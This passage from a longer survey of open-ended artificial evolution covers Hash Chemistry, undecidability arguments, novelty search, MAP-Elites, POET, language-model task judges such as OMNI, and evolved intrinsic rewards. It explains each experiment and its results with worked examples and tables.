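In 50 runs of 2,000 steps, all 1,000 single types soon appeared, so novelty at that level ended. The number of different groups that had copied themselves kept rising almost linearly. The average size of a copied group rose very slowly, from about 3.4 members at step 100 to 4.3 at step 2,000 on Sayama's fitted curve. If that curve continued, the average would reach ten after about 120 billion steps.

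Sayama then replaced the hash function with random scores redrawn each time, so that no group was consistently better than another. Every population died out when the scores ranged from 0 to 1. When they ranged from 0.2 to 1, most populations survived and produced about three times as many kinds of group as Hash Chemistry did, but average group size stopped rising. Combining elements can therefore produce much novelty without adaptation, but the growth in group size depended on selection.

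### Scores without meaning

An obvious objection to Hash Chemistry is that even a score of 0.99 doesn't mean a group is better at moving, finding food or solving problems. Hash functions also scramble their input, so a group's score doesn't help predict what the score would be if the group had one more particle. Evolution can keep high-scoring combinations found by chance, but they reveal no pattern that would make the next one easier to find. The model can therefore show replicating groups becoming larger, but not more capable.

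Sayama himself called for more meaningful ways to score groups. In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) call hash functions a convenient stand-in and suggest trying language models as judges. They also distinguish a group's hash score from its actual fitness, which depends partly on space and its neighbours. This makes the ecology less arbitrary but doesn't give the scores any meaning.

Later versions removed some of the original model's practical limits. The original's main experiments took a month on one computer, and its limit on crowding made the number of possible groups finite. *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System* (2024) dropped space and had randomly chosen groups compete in pairs. Groups grew much more than in the original, but Horiguchi and Sayama report that strong selection left little diversity. A first version on a grid produced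 no meaningful adaptation.

The next version, Structural Cellular Hash Chemistry, treats each connected patch of occupied cells as an individual. When two patches compete, the program copies the one with the higher score over the other, with random changes. Horiguchi and Sayama report that this version shows continuing adaptation, growth in size, spatial interactions and diversity, all with a manageable amount of computation.

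They then tested two changes to the contests, with 30 runs for each combination of settings. Limiting contests to nearby patches helped larger patterns evolve. The other change was to decide some contests by hashing the two patches together, so A could beat B, B could beat C and C could beat A. The number of different patterns was highest when hashing decided about 40 per cent of contests. When it decided every contest, patterns stayed small, apparently because none had a lasting advantage.

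These experiments support the idea that selection on groups can sustain novelty, but they don't show that older systems stopped producing it because they ran out of possible forms. Tierra's language has 32 instructions, so there are 32⁸⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible programs of 80 instructions. No run could have tried more than a tiny fraction of them. If Tierra ran out of anything, it was useful behaviours that mutation could reach, and a larger space of combinations helps only if it contains more such behaviours.

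### Does open-endedness require undecidability?

A question is undecidable if no single algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The best-known example is whether a given program will ever stop. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) argues that a strong form of open-ended evolution requires undecidability.

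In this model, evolution is a deterministic computation that moves from one state to the next. A state is adapted if a short program can compute the environment from it. For example, an organism is adapted if its genome, together with the rules for reading it, gives the location of food.

Under their basic definition, a system is open-ended if every state is eventually followed by a more complex one. If complexity means the length of the shortest program that produces a state, a machine that counts upwards qualifies, because some large numbers have no short description. Their stronger definition therefore excludes large drops in complexity. Their proof also uses complexity measures that give random strings low values.

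The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose an algorithm could find the time of every adapted state.
2. To find the time of the millionth adapted state, one would then need only that algorithm and the number 1,000,000.
3. The algorithm stays the same for every later state, so the only part of the description that grows is the number.
4. Infinitely many numbers are effectively random and contain almost no structure. At those points, the measured complexity falls back to a nearly constant level.
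5. Complexity therefore cannot keep growing without large drops, which contradicts the stronger definition.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues proved that if a system is open-ended in the strong sense, no algorithm can find all its adapted states. The proof applies to deterministic, computable systems with infinitely many possible states and to three specific measures of complexity. They conjecture that the same holds for similar measures.

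This doesn't explain why actual simulations stop producing novelty. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a deterministic program running without input must eventually halt or repeat itself, and the infinite case never arises. Undecidability also doesn't distinguish a rich evolving world from a dull one, because any language that can express every computation leads to undecidable questions once memory is unlimited.

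López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, looked for a practical counterpart. A random Boolean network is a set of switches, each turned on or off by a fixed rule that depends on certain other switches. Since there are finitely many combinations, an ordinary network always ends in a repeating cycle. Their measure, Ω, is higher when a network spends long periods in long cycles:

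Ω = (d₁k₁ + d₂k₂ + …) / T²

Here d is the time spent in a cycle, k is the number of states in it and T is the length of the run. A network that spends a million steps in a cycle of ten states scores 0.00001, and its score approaches zero as the run gets longer.

The researchers simulated 1,000 networks of 100 switches at each of several connection densities, running each network for a million steps. They compared ordinary networks with versions that occasionally changed between sets of rules, made some rules depend on context or allowed local contradictions. When all switches updated together, changing between sets of rules scored highest at low to medium density, and context-dependent rules scored highest at high density. When the researchers made the wiring less uniform and updated random groups of switches, changing between sets of rules scored almost zero. Random errors in the rules scored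 poorly throughout, so adding noise is not enough.

López-Díaz and colleagues call these mechanisms "undecidability-adjacent", a looser notion than the one in the proof. A network of 100 switches has a finite number of states, and the changes add randomness, which the proof excludes. The networks also don't reproduce or undergo selection. The experiment shows which changes help a network move between lasting patterns, but it cannot show that undecidability sustains evolution.

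### Are the runs just too small and too short?

The simplest explanation is that digital evolution needs more space and time. Earth's biosphere has had about four billion years and an entire planet, whereas Geb's main runs had room for at most 400 agents. Soros and Stanley doubt that time is the only thing missing, but the experiments so far don't rule out that scale matters a lot.

In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured complexity in a Tierra run of six billion instructions, counting roughly how many instructions in a program mattered to its behaviour. If 20 positions in an 80-instruction program could hold any instruction without changing what the program does, its complexity is 60. Program length rose from 80 to as much as 526 instructions, but complexity didn't increase. The original 80-instruction program had a complexity of about 70, while a later one with 397 instructions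 had about 34.

The programs had plenty of room to become more complex and filled it mostly with code that made no difference. This supports the view that Tierra's simple environment offered them little else to do. But Standish acknowledged that his run wasn't especially long and that real complexity might take much longer to build up in the unused parts of a program.

Horiguchi and Sayama tested the effect of grid size more directly by running Structural Cellular Hash Chemistry on grids of different widths for 20,000 steps. On grids up to 300 cells wide, patches stayed at an average of two or three cells. On a grid 320 cells wide, one giant structure took over in five of ten runs. A researcher who tried only small grids would have concluded that large structures could not evolve under these rules.

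The giants took over because the program selects contestants by picking occupied cells at random. A patch with 10 per cent of the occupied cells has a 19 per cent chance of being in a given contest, and it grows further if it wins. On small grids, the edges stopped growing patches before they could dominate. When the researchers joined opposite edges so that patterns could wrap around, giants took over in 29 of 30 runs, including those on the smallest grids.

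The boundary caused this apparent effect of scale. The takeover also made one structure dominate, rather than producing the diversity that people hope for from larger runs. On a grid 200 cells wide, the number of different patterns kept rising even though their size did not, so a small world can keep producing novelty after its organisms have stopped growing.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to vary the size and length of runs independently of the rules, with many runs for each setting. The results to look for are:

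| Explanation | Larger and longer runs, same rules | Same size and length, different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Too little space or time | Useful novelty continues for longer | Changing the rules makes little difference |
| A missing condition | Novelty still stops at about the same point | Adding the condition keeps novelty going |
| Too few useful forms | The same forms keep turning up | Allowing useful combinations produces new ones |

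No finite run could test undecidability in the strict sense, since every finite record is consistent with both a decidable and an undecidable system. The other explanations may apply together. For example, a richer environment might make no difference until a population is large enough to support several ways of life.

How quickly novelty increases with scale matters as much as whether it increases. Geb's complexity rose with the size of its world, but so slowly that no practical amount of computing would increase it much.

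## Rewarding novelty and making the environment grow

Engineers who want evolution to continue can select directly for behaviour unlike anything the population has done before, or add new problems as agents solve the old ones, rather than wait for novelty to arise in the simulated world. Both methods use imposed selection, since a test that the designers wrote determines which agents the program copies.

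### Deceptive objectives and novelty search

Most evolutionary algorithms score individuals by how close they come to a goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that this can prevent a search from reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is a two-legged robot that walks, and the score is the distance it covers. At first every robot falls over. A robot that topples forward scores better than one that swings its legs and falls on the spot, so selection discards the second robot even though it was closer to walking. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when following the score is unlikely to lead to the goal in a reasonable time.

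Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal:

1. The researcher chooses a behaviour description, which is a list of numbers that records what an individual did. For a robot in a maze, it can be the coordinates of the place where the robot stopped.
2. The program finds the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones, and averages their distances from the new behaviour.
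3. The individuals with the highest averages reproduce, with mutations.
4. Any behaviour that scores above a threshold enters the archive, so later individuals earn little by repeating it.

The novelty score of a behaviour x is therefore:

ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)) / k

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest known behaviours. In the maze experiments, dist was the squared distance between the points where two robots stopped. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest predecessors scores about 4.7, while one that stops 10, 11 and 12 units away scores about 122.

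The maze robots had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. Their neural networks started small and gained units and connections over the generations. Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with selection for stopping near the goal and with random selection, using the same evolutionary algorithm each time. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, and a robot had to move away from the goal to get round them. The table gives the number of runs that produced a robot able to reach the goal:

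| Maze | Selection for novelty | Selection for closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than chance. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar result from a maze that selection for closeness never solved in 100 runs. Novelty search solved it 48 times, and surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from a prediction based on recent generations, solved it 67 times.

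The maze without outer walls shows why this success doesn't settle whether rewarding novelty produces capability. A robot could leave the maze and keep stopping in new places in the empty space outside, without learning anything about getting past walls. In the closed maze, the only new places left took some skill to reach, so the walls helped direct the search toward skill, as an objective usually does.

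The behaviour description matters just as much. When Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times instead of once, the search did about as well, even though this made the description 400 numbers long. When they recorded only which of 16 large squares the robot stopped in, the search took about three times as many trials but still usually succeeded. When they recorded only how close the robot was to the goal, the search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Two robots at the same distance from the goal then count as identical, even if they stopped on opposite sides of the goal, so this description can hide a detour that leads to a solution.

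### The best solution of each kind

Novelty search does not reward improving a behaviour it has already found. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, an algorithm that searches for variety and quality together. A user picks a measure of performance and a few features that should vary. For robot bodies, performance might be speed, and the features might be height and weight. The program divides each feature's range into intervals, creating a grid with a cell for every combination, such as tall and light.

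MAP-Elites places some random robot designs in a grid, where each cell covers a small range of heights and weights. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a mutated copy of its design, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. The copy goes into the cell that matches its height and weight, unless that cell already holds a faster design. A slow, heavy robot can survive because it competes only with robots of about the same height and weight, and one of its descendants may turn out to be the fastest light robot.

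Mouret and Clune report that the algorithm often finds a better overall solution than searches that look only for the best one. But they called their experiments preliminary and planned to redo them all.

The drawback is that a person chooses the features, and the program looks for variety only in those. If nobody included a feature for the number of legs, a six-legged robot is kept only if it outperforms a four-legged one of the same size. Adding features takes much more computing, because each one multiplies the number of cells. Three features with ten intervals each make 1,000 cells, and six make a million. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, acknowledge that MAP-Elites already needs a great many trials. Even with unlimited computing, the process ends when every reachable cell holds its best possible design.

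### Courses that evolve with their walkers

An agent in a fixed maze or grid eventually runs out of new things to find. An earlier method called minimal criterion coevolution avoids this by evolving mazes along with the networks that solve them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. The mazes became more complex over a run. However, the method rejects any maze that no network can solve immediately, even if one could learn to solve it with a little practice, and it puts no pressure on networks to solve any maze well.

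Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, added training. Their system evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and pairs every course with its own neural network. It starts with flat ground and an untrained network, and then repeats these steps:

1. **Mutate a course.** When a walker scores at least 200 on its course, that course may have offspring. A mutation changes the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height or number of steps, or the roughness of the ground.
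2. **Filter the new courses.** The system tries a walker on each new course. It rejects the course as too hard if the walker scores below 50 and as too easy if it scores above 300. It gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones. At most 20 courses are active, and the oldest make way for new ones.
3. **Train each walker on its own course.** The system tries 512 slightly altered versions of the network and shifts the network towards the alterations that scored well.
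4. **Transfer walkers.** At intervals, the system tries the walkers from all the other courses on each course. If one of them does better than the current walker, a copy of it takes over.

Walkers earn points for moving forward and lose 100 for falling. A walker solves a course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

To test whether the evolving courses were necessary, Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had created and solved. The best scores from five attempts were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. These walkers had learned to move forward and stop at the first serious obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. This is another example of deception, and more training on the same course didn't overcome it.

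In a tougher comparison, new walkers followed a gradual curriculum, starting on flat ground and moving through courses that became more like the target each time. They often solved the easiest target courses but failed on the harder ones. The comparison favours POET somewhat, because the researchers chose the targets from courses that POET had already solved. They also gave the curriculum only as much training as POET had used on the target's direct line of ancestors, which leaves out the training of other walkers in the population. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET isn't guaranteed to solve a course chosen in advance.

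The strongest evidence that transfers help comes from runs without them. Wang and colleagues classed a course as extremely challenging if its stumps, gaps and roughness all exceeded set levels well above those of a standard test course. All three runs of the full POET algorithm solved such courses, but three runs without transfers solved none.

One transfer shows how this helps. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175 the upright walker moved back to the flat course, replaced the crouching one, and scored 349 after further training. When the researchers instead left the crouching walker on flat ground for 3,000 iterations, it reached 309 and never stood up.

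POET's simulator leaves its walkers fairly little room to develop. Every course is a strip of ground with the same few kinds of obstacle, and the researchers capped the size of each. The walker's body never changes, so some gaps would be too wide for any walker to jump, however well it trained. Its network has about 2,800 adjustable numbers. Computing power was also a constraint, since each of the three main runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores. *Enhanced POET* (2020) says that the limited domain and the lack of a general measure of open-ended progress made it hard to establish the original system's potential.

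### Competition and generated games

Agents can also make the environment harder for one another. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does and nobody has to design harder levels. This has worked very well in board games such as Go. But Lehman and Stanley list three ways in which competitive co-evolution has stalled in practice:

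- **It settles.** Both sides reach a mediocre strategy that neither has a reason to abandon.
- **It cycles.** If rock gives way to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock, each winner beats the last one and nobody gets better.
- **It disengages.** If one side wins every match, all its opponents score zero. Selection then can't distinguish a hopeless opponent from one that nearly won.

Even if an arms race avoids all three problems, agents learn only what helps them in that game. Wang and colleagues point out that agents won't learn to write poetry by competing at Go, or at pushing each other off a pedestal, no matter how long they compete. They conclude that the environment has to change too, eventually including the reward.

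XLand, the system in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), generates varied three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games to play in them. Agents train in generations, and each new generation starts by learning to imitate the best agent of the previous one. The researchers judged agents by percentiles of their scores over a set of test tasks. The tenth percentile, for example, shows how an agent does on its weaker tasks, which a good average could hide.

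The agents appeared broadly capable on tasks the researchers had kept out of training. They failed completely on only a small percentage, which were impossible for people too. This is real generalisation, since an agent that had memorised its training games would have failed on new ones. But the test tasks came from the same space of worlds and games, so success on them doesn't show that the agents could do anything outside XLand. The researchers also redefined their measure of progress across generations, which makes it weaker evidence of capability growth than a fixed test from elsewhere.

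*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) describes the usual mathematical setting for this kind of research, in which the set of possible environments is known during training, but nobody knows which of them the agent will face later. "Open-ended" training in this setting prepares an agent for any environment in a predefined set.

Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, make a related objection to both POET and XLand. They argue that these systems handle variation within one family of generated environments, and that their agents reuse a skill in similar situations but don't break it into parts that they can recombine elsewhere. POET's transfers fit this description because they copy a whole network, so they can't combine one walker's jump with another's balance for a course with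 both gaps and stumps. Momennejad and Raileanu propose training systems to build solutions from a small set of reusable operations. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't show that such training would keep producing new abilities.

### A language model chooses the next task

In a larger space of tasks, most are not worth learning. Learning progress steers a curious robot away from noise, but not away from these tasks. A kitchen robot, for example, can keep making progress by laying the same cutlery in slightly different positions. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. Such models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which people constantly show what they find interesting or dull.

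OMNI first measures how quickly the agent's success rate on each task is changing. Falling rates count as well as rising ones, so the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting. A language model then receives a list of the tasks the agent already does well and labels the others as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the chance of practising a boring task by 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game of gathering materials and making tools. They took 15 tasks from the game and added 90 boring variations, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 impossible tasks. If the agent were making equal progress on all the possible tasks, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would give the 15 interesting ones about 14 per cent of its practice. Adding a judge that labelled every task correctly would raise this to over 99 per cent.

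They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks that combine up to five instructions, and a simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks. In the kitchen, GPT-4 invented new tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. Removing the judge leaves learning progress alone, and removing learning progress as well leaves random choice. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs:

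| How the program chose tasks | Crafter: all 105 possible tasks | Crafter: the 15 interesting tasks | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and the judge | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

A task counted as learned once the agent's success rate reached 20 per cent in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60 per cent in the kitchen. In Crafter, the judge also helped the agent learn more of the boring tasks, even though the agent rarely practised them. This is presumably because an agent that can collect one piece of wood already has most of the skill it needs to collect three.

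The kitchen result is harder to interpret. The other two methods drew their tasks from random combinations of up to ten conditions, and most of these were too difficult. GPT-4 might have done better mainly by suggesting easier tasks, whether or not they were more interesting.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with an oracle designed to make the right choices, which did hardly any better in Crafter and BabyAI. The language model therefore didn't hold the agent back in these tests, but judging the tasks was easy because the researchers had made the boring ones by repeating the interesting ones. OMNI also beat learning progress alone when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones or the same tasks under other names. Because the researchers had removed hunger and enemies from Crafter to let the agent concentrate on gathering and crafting, these experiments don't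 show how a judge would work alongside bodily drives.

Using a model to judge which tasks are interesting creates a new weakness if the task generator is trained on those judgments. Zhang and colleagues expect that such a generator would eventually find tasks that the model rates as interesting but that aren't. They suggest correcting the model with regular human feedback. That might work, but it would bring back the supervision that unsupervised evolution was meant to avoid.

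*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write whole environments. The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed. It picks one at random, retrieves the tasks most similar to it and asks a language model to describe a new task that the agent could learn. A second call turns the description into Python code for the world, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. If the code doesn't compile, the model gets up to five tries to fix it. A further check compares the finished task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds too little. An agent then trains on the task, and an automatic detector determines whether the agent has succeeded.

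For a task such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, the system has to write code for the bridge, its movement, a reward for progress and a rule that ends the attempt when the robot falls off. Faldor and colleagues note that Python can express any computable environment, so in principle the generator could produce anything from logic problems to adventure games. In their experiments, it wrote code for one physics simulator. To save computation, they used a robot with only six actions, including doing nothing. They also trained a separate agent for each task, so the collection can gain abilities without any single agent becoming more versatile.

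The archive has no fixed limit, but the language model can process only part of it at a time, so the system needs the further check. That check also compares a new task with only a few old ones, so it measures novelty only locally. More fundamentally, a model that learned what is interesting from human writing may be a poor judge of abilities that nobody has written about.

Recent work changes what the judge looks at or what kind of problem the system generates. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, a model that can process images inspects the behaviour of trained agents. *DéjàQ* (2026) is about evolving problems that are diverse, learnable and verifiable. Verifiable problems make it harder for a wrong answer to count as a success, but a correct answer doesn't show that the problem was worth solving.

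## Evolving the drives themselves

In the experiments described earlier, engineers wrote the reward formulas for hunger, curiosity and control. Nobody designed animals' preferences, so, as Belikov notes, evolution must have produced them. Researchers can copy this process by putting the reward in the genome. An agent then inherits a rule that rates situations as good or bad, and learns during its life to reach the situations the rule rates highly. An agent whose rule suits its world tends to leave more offspring, which inherit the rule with small changes.

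Selection acts only on which agents survive and reproduce, whereas learning can use what an agent senses at every moment. The survey *Learning and evolution* points out that this sensory information shows only very indirectly how well the agent is doing or how it should change its behaviour. An inherited reward can turn this information into a signal the agent can learn from.

### Two inherited networks

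In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Their agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores that hunt them, trees to hide in and walls that injure them on contact. The paper left out many settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and published a full specification in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*.

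In the rebuilt version, the grid is 100 by 100 cells. An agent can store up to 100 units of energy and uses 0.3 on each move, so a full store lasts about 333 moves. Eating a plant fills the store, and eating a corpse adds up to 50 units. A carnivore's attack or a collision with a wall removes a tenth of full health. An agent needs 60 units of energy to reproduce and uses 50 of them. It dies when its energy or health reaches zero.

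Each agent inherits two small neural networks that receive the same inputs:

- The **action network** chooses a move. The agent inherits its starting weights, and learning changes them.
- The **evaluation network** gives the current situation a single rating. Its weights stay fixed for the agent's whole life.

The reward for a move is the change in the rating:

r = E(after) − E(before)

Suppose the evaluation network gives nearby plants a weight of +1. An agent's signal for a plant is 0.5 at a distance of four cells and 0.67 at three. A step towards the plant therefore earns a reward of about 0.17, and the agent learns to approach food. With a weight of −1, the same step earns about −0.17, and the agent learns to walk away from food. It cannot correct this mistake, because its evaluation weights never change. It will probably starve before it reproduces, which is how selection removes bad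 motives from the population.

### Learning, evolution, both and neither

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials for each combination of learning and evolution. A trial ended when every agent had died, or after 2,000 steps:

| Agents | Mean survival in steps | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 | 347 |
| Fixed random weights | 905.4 | 133 |
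| Random walk | 863.8 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 | 92 |

Adding evolution extended survival by 61 steps in agents that learned and shortened it by 69 steps in agents that didn't. The standard errors were between 5 and 8 steps, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The results support the claim that evolution and learning together do more than either alone. Ackley and Littman had reached the same overall conclusion from their original simulations.

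A likely reason is that a good motive is easier to evolve than good behaviour. The evaluation network needs 28 weights, one for each input, while the action network has two outputs and needs 56. Positive weights on the four plant inputs are enough to make food attractive, but an action network that has to work from birth needs a different combination of weights for a plant in each direction. Selection also had little time to find those combinations, since 2,000 steps is only six times as long as an agent with a full store can keep moving without eating.

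How an agent's behaviour was represented mattered more than whether the agent evolved. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced each network with an ordered list of two adjustable rules, in which the second rule has influence only to the extent that the first does not apply. Rule-based agents that learned but did not evolve survived for 1,149.1 steps, longer than network-based agents that did both. Rule-based agents that did both survived for 1,277.1 steps. Switching from networks to rules, a change made by the researchers rather than by evolution, therefore added about 202 steps when agents both learned and evolved.

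### How learned behaviour becomes innate

In this world, an agent that learns to approach plants doesn't pass that skill on, because learning changes its action network but not its genome. Over many generations, though, ordinary selection can replace the learned behaviour with an inherited one, because an agent born by chance with a tendency to approach plants spends less time learning, eats sooner and is more likely to reproduce. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896.

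Hinton and Nowlan gave a simple demonstration in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each genome in their simulation controls 20 switches, and only one of the roughly one million possible settings has any value. A setting with 19 correct switches is worth no more than one with none, so selection alone cannot favor settings that are nearly correct.

Their genomes can also leave some switches open. An individual then gets 1,000 random guesses at the open switches, and its fitness depends on how many guesses remain when it finds the right setting:

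fitness = 1 + 19 × (guesses left) / 1,000

If an individual has ten open switches and all its others are correct, it has 1,024 combinations to guess from and about a 62 per cent chance of finding the right one. With five open, it has only 32 combinations and needs about 32 guesses on average, which gives it a fitness of about 19.4. With none open, its fitness is 20. Learning therefore lets selection work gradually, because each additional correct switch improves fitness.

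The process can stop before everything is innate, because agents gain little from being born with something they can learn quickly. On the same numbers, closing the last five switches raises fitness by only about 3 per cent.

Ackley and Littman followed one successful population far beyond their original time limit. Over runs of more than three million steps, they found both the Baldwin effect and a second process called shielding, in which a good inborn action network protects a bad evaluation network from selection. Agents that approach food from birth can survive even if their evaluation network rates food badly, so mutations can damage that network without greatly reducing how many offspring the agents have.

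The Baldwin effect can therefore erode the motives that made it possible. Selection maintains a motive only while agents need to learn from it. When behaviour becomes innate, the motive can decay, and the population may then have no reliable motive to learn from if its world changes. Ackley and Littman's long-lived population eventually died out.

### Why the best reward differs from fitness

It might seem that evolution should make the reward equal to fitness. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg explained why this is often a poor choice in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). They defined the optimal reward as:

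r* = the reward r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

Here R is the set of candidate rewards, h is the life history of an agent that learns from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The agent never sees its fitness score. The average E covers the environments the agent might be born into and chance events during its life. To compare two rewards, a researcher gives each to new learners in many of these environments and checks which group has higher average fitness.

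In their hunger-and-thirst example, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and these corners vary between environments. Fitness is the number of time steps when the agent isn't hungry. Eating relieves hunger only briefly, and the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

When the reward equals fitness, an agent is rewarded only for relieving hunger. An untrained agent must drink, find the food and eat before thirst returns, with no reward for drinking. If it wanders for 30 steps between water and food, its chance of arriving without thirst is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. The best rewards that Singh and colleagues found were also higher when the agent was not thirsty, although the fitness score does not include thirst. Agents that learned from those rewards achieved higher fitness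 than agents rewarded directly for fitness.

The reward for avoiding thirst must also be the right size. To keep the sums simple, suppose that thirst always returns after exactly ten steps, food is five steps from water and each step spent eating pays 1. An agent that commutes drinks for one step, walks for five, eats for five and walks back for five. It spends 5 of every 16 steps eating and 10 without thirst. An agent that stays beside the water avoids thirst for 10 of every 11 steps but never eats. Their average rewards per step are:

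| Reward for each step without thirst | Commuting | Staying beside the water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.82 |

With a reward of 0.1, the agent has a reason to find water and a stronger reason to go on to the food. With a reward of 2, its best strategy is to stay beside the water, even though it starves. In this example, the best strategy changes at a reward of about 1.1.

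The best reward differs from fitness because the learner is limited. A perfect planner who knew the whole grid would need no extra reward for drinking, since it could work out that drinking makes eating possible. A learner with little time and no map benefits from the extra reward. That reward must also work in every environment the agent may be born into. A reward for avoiding thirst is useful wherever the water is, but a reward for going to the north-east corner is not. Evolution can therefore build what is constant across environments into the reward, while the agent learns details such as where the water is.

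A reward is optimal only for a fixed set of environments and a fixed kind of learner. Once selection has found that reward, a better one becomes possible only if the environments or the learners change, or if the set of possible rewards grows.

### Adjusting the reward by gradient

Testing every candidate reward for a whole lifetime takes a lot of computing. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, adjusted the reward while the agent was still learning. Their method uses an intrinsic reward with adjustable numbers and repeats two steps:

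1. Change the policy slightly so that it earns more of the task reward and the intrinsic reward combined.
2. Calculate how a small change in the intrinsic reward would have altered the new policy's success at the task, and adjust the intrinsic reward in the direction that helps.

For example, an agent might get points only for opening a door, but have to pick up a key first. If rewarding it for going near the key leads to a policy that opens the door more often, the second step increases that reward. The gradient shows the effect of many small adjustments at once, so the program doesn't have to breed a separate population for each one.

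This is much faster than selection, but the outer loop is still supervised because the second step needs a task score from a designer. The intrinsic reward can become very good at helping an agent open doors, for example, but it gives the agent no reason to become good at anything that doesn't affect the score.

### Parents that revise the reward

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024) revises the reward without using an outside score. Its simulated creatures, called Ents, live for up to about 200 seconds in a three-dimensional world where they eat plants, collect objects and reproduce. Their reward is a weighted sum of seven components, including food eaten, offspring, pain and coins collected. A young Ent inherits six adjustable weights from its mother. The seventh weight, for pain, never changes, so it serves as a fixed reference for the others.

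An Ent also inherits an expectation of how much reward it should have earned from each component by a given age. When it becomes a mother, the program compares this expectation with what it has actually earned from each component. If it was expected to have earned 10 from coins but has earned 14, its offspring inherit a slightly larger weight for coins and a higher expectation. If it has earned only 6, they inherit a smaller weight and a lower expectation. Unlike in the Baldwin effect, the mother's experience directly changes what its offspring inherit.

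Coins initially did not benefit the Ents, although the hand-written starting reward favoured collecting them. Bailey gradually added more coins, until collecting them could take so much time that the population would starve. In later experiments, coins acted as vitamins or poisons, and the Ents gained an action that initially carried no reward. Bailey reports that the population gave up the harmful behaviour, did more of what helped it and responded appropriately to new items, without anyone adjusting the reward by hand.

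This success depends on selection as well as the update rule. Under this rule, a mother that collects unusually many coins passes on a stronger attraction to coins, even if they are harmful. Selection has to correct this, because an Ent that spends too long collecting coins is less likely to live long enough and store enough energy to become a mother. Bailey compares the result to a majority vote among parents.

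This system goes further than a fixed reward because its motives can change when the environment does. But the Ents can only change the weights of components that Bailey listed in advance. They can stop valuing coins, but can't develop a motive for something that the reward formula doesn't include. Bailey also introduced each new challenge, so the experiments show that the population can adapt to change, but not that it would create new challenges for itself.

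### Evolution inside robot groups

Embodied evolution moves selection out of a central computer and into a group of working robots. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) put eight small robots in a pen with a lamp. Reaching the lamp raised a robot's energy score. Each robot broadcast parts of its neural network to nearby robots, more often if its score was high, and a robot with a low score was more likely to accept what it received. Networks that steered robots towards the lamp spread through the group while the robots were running.

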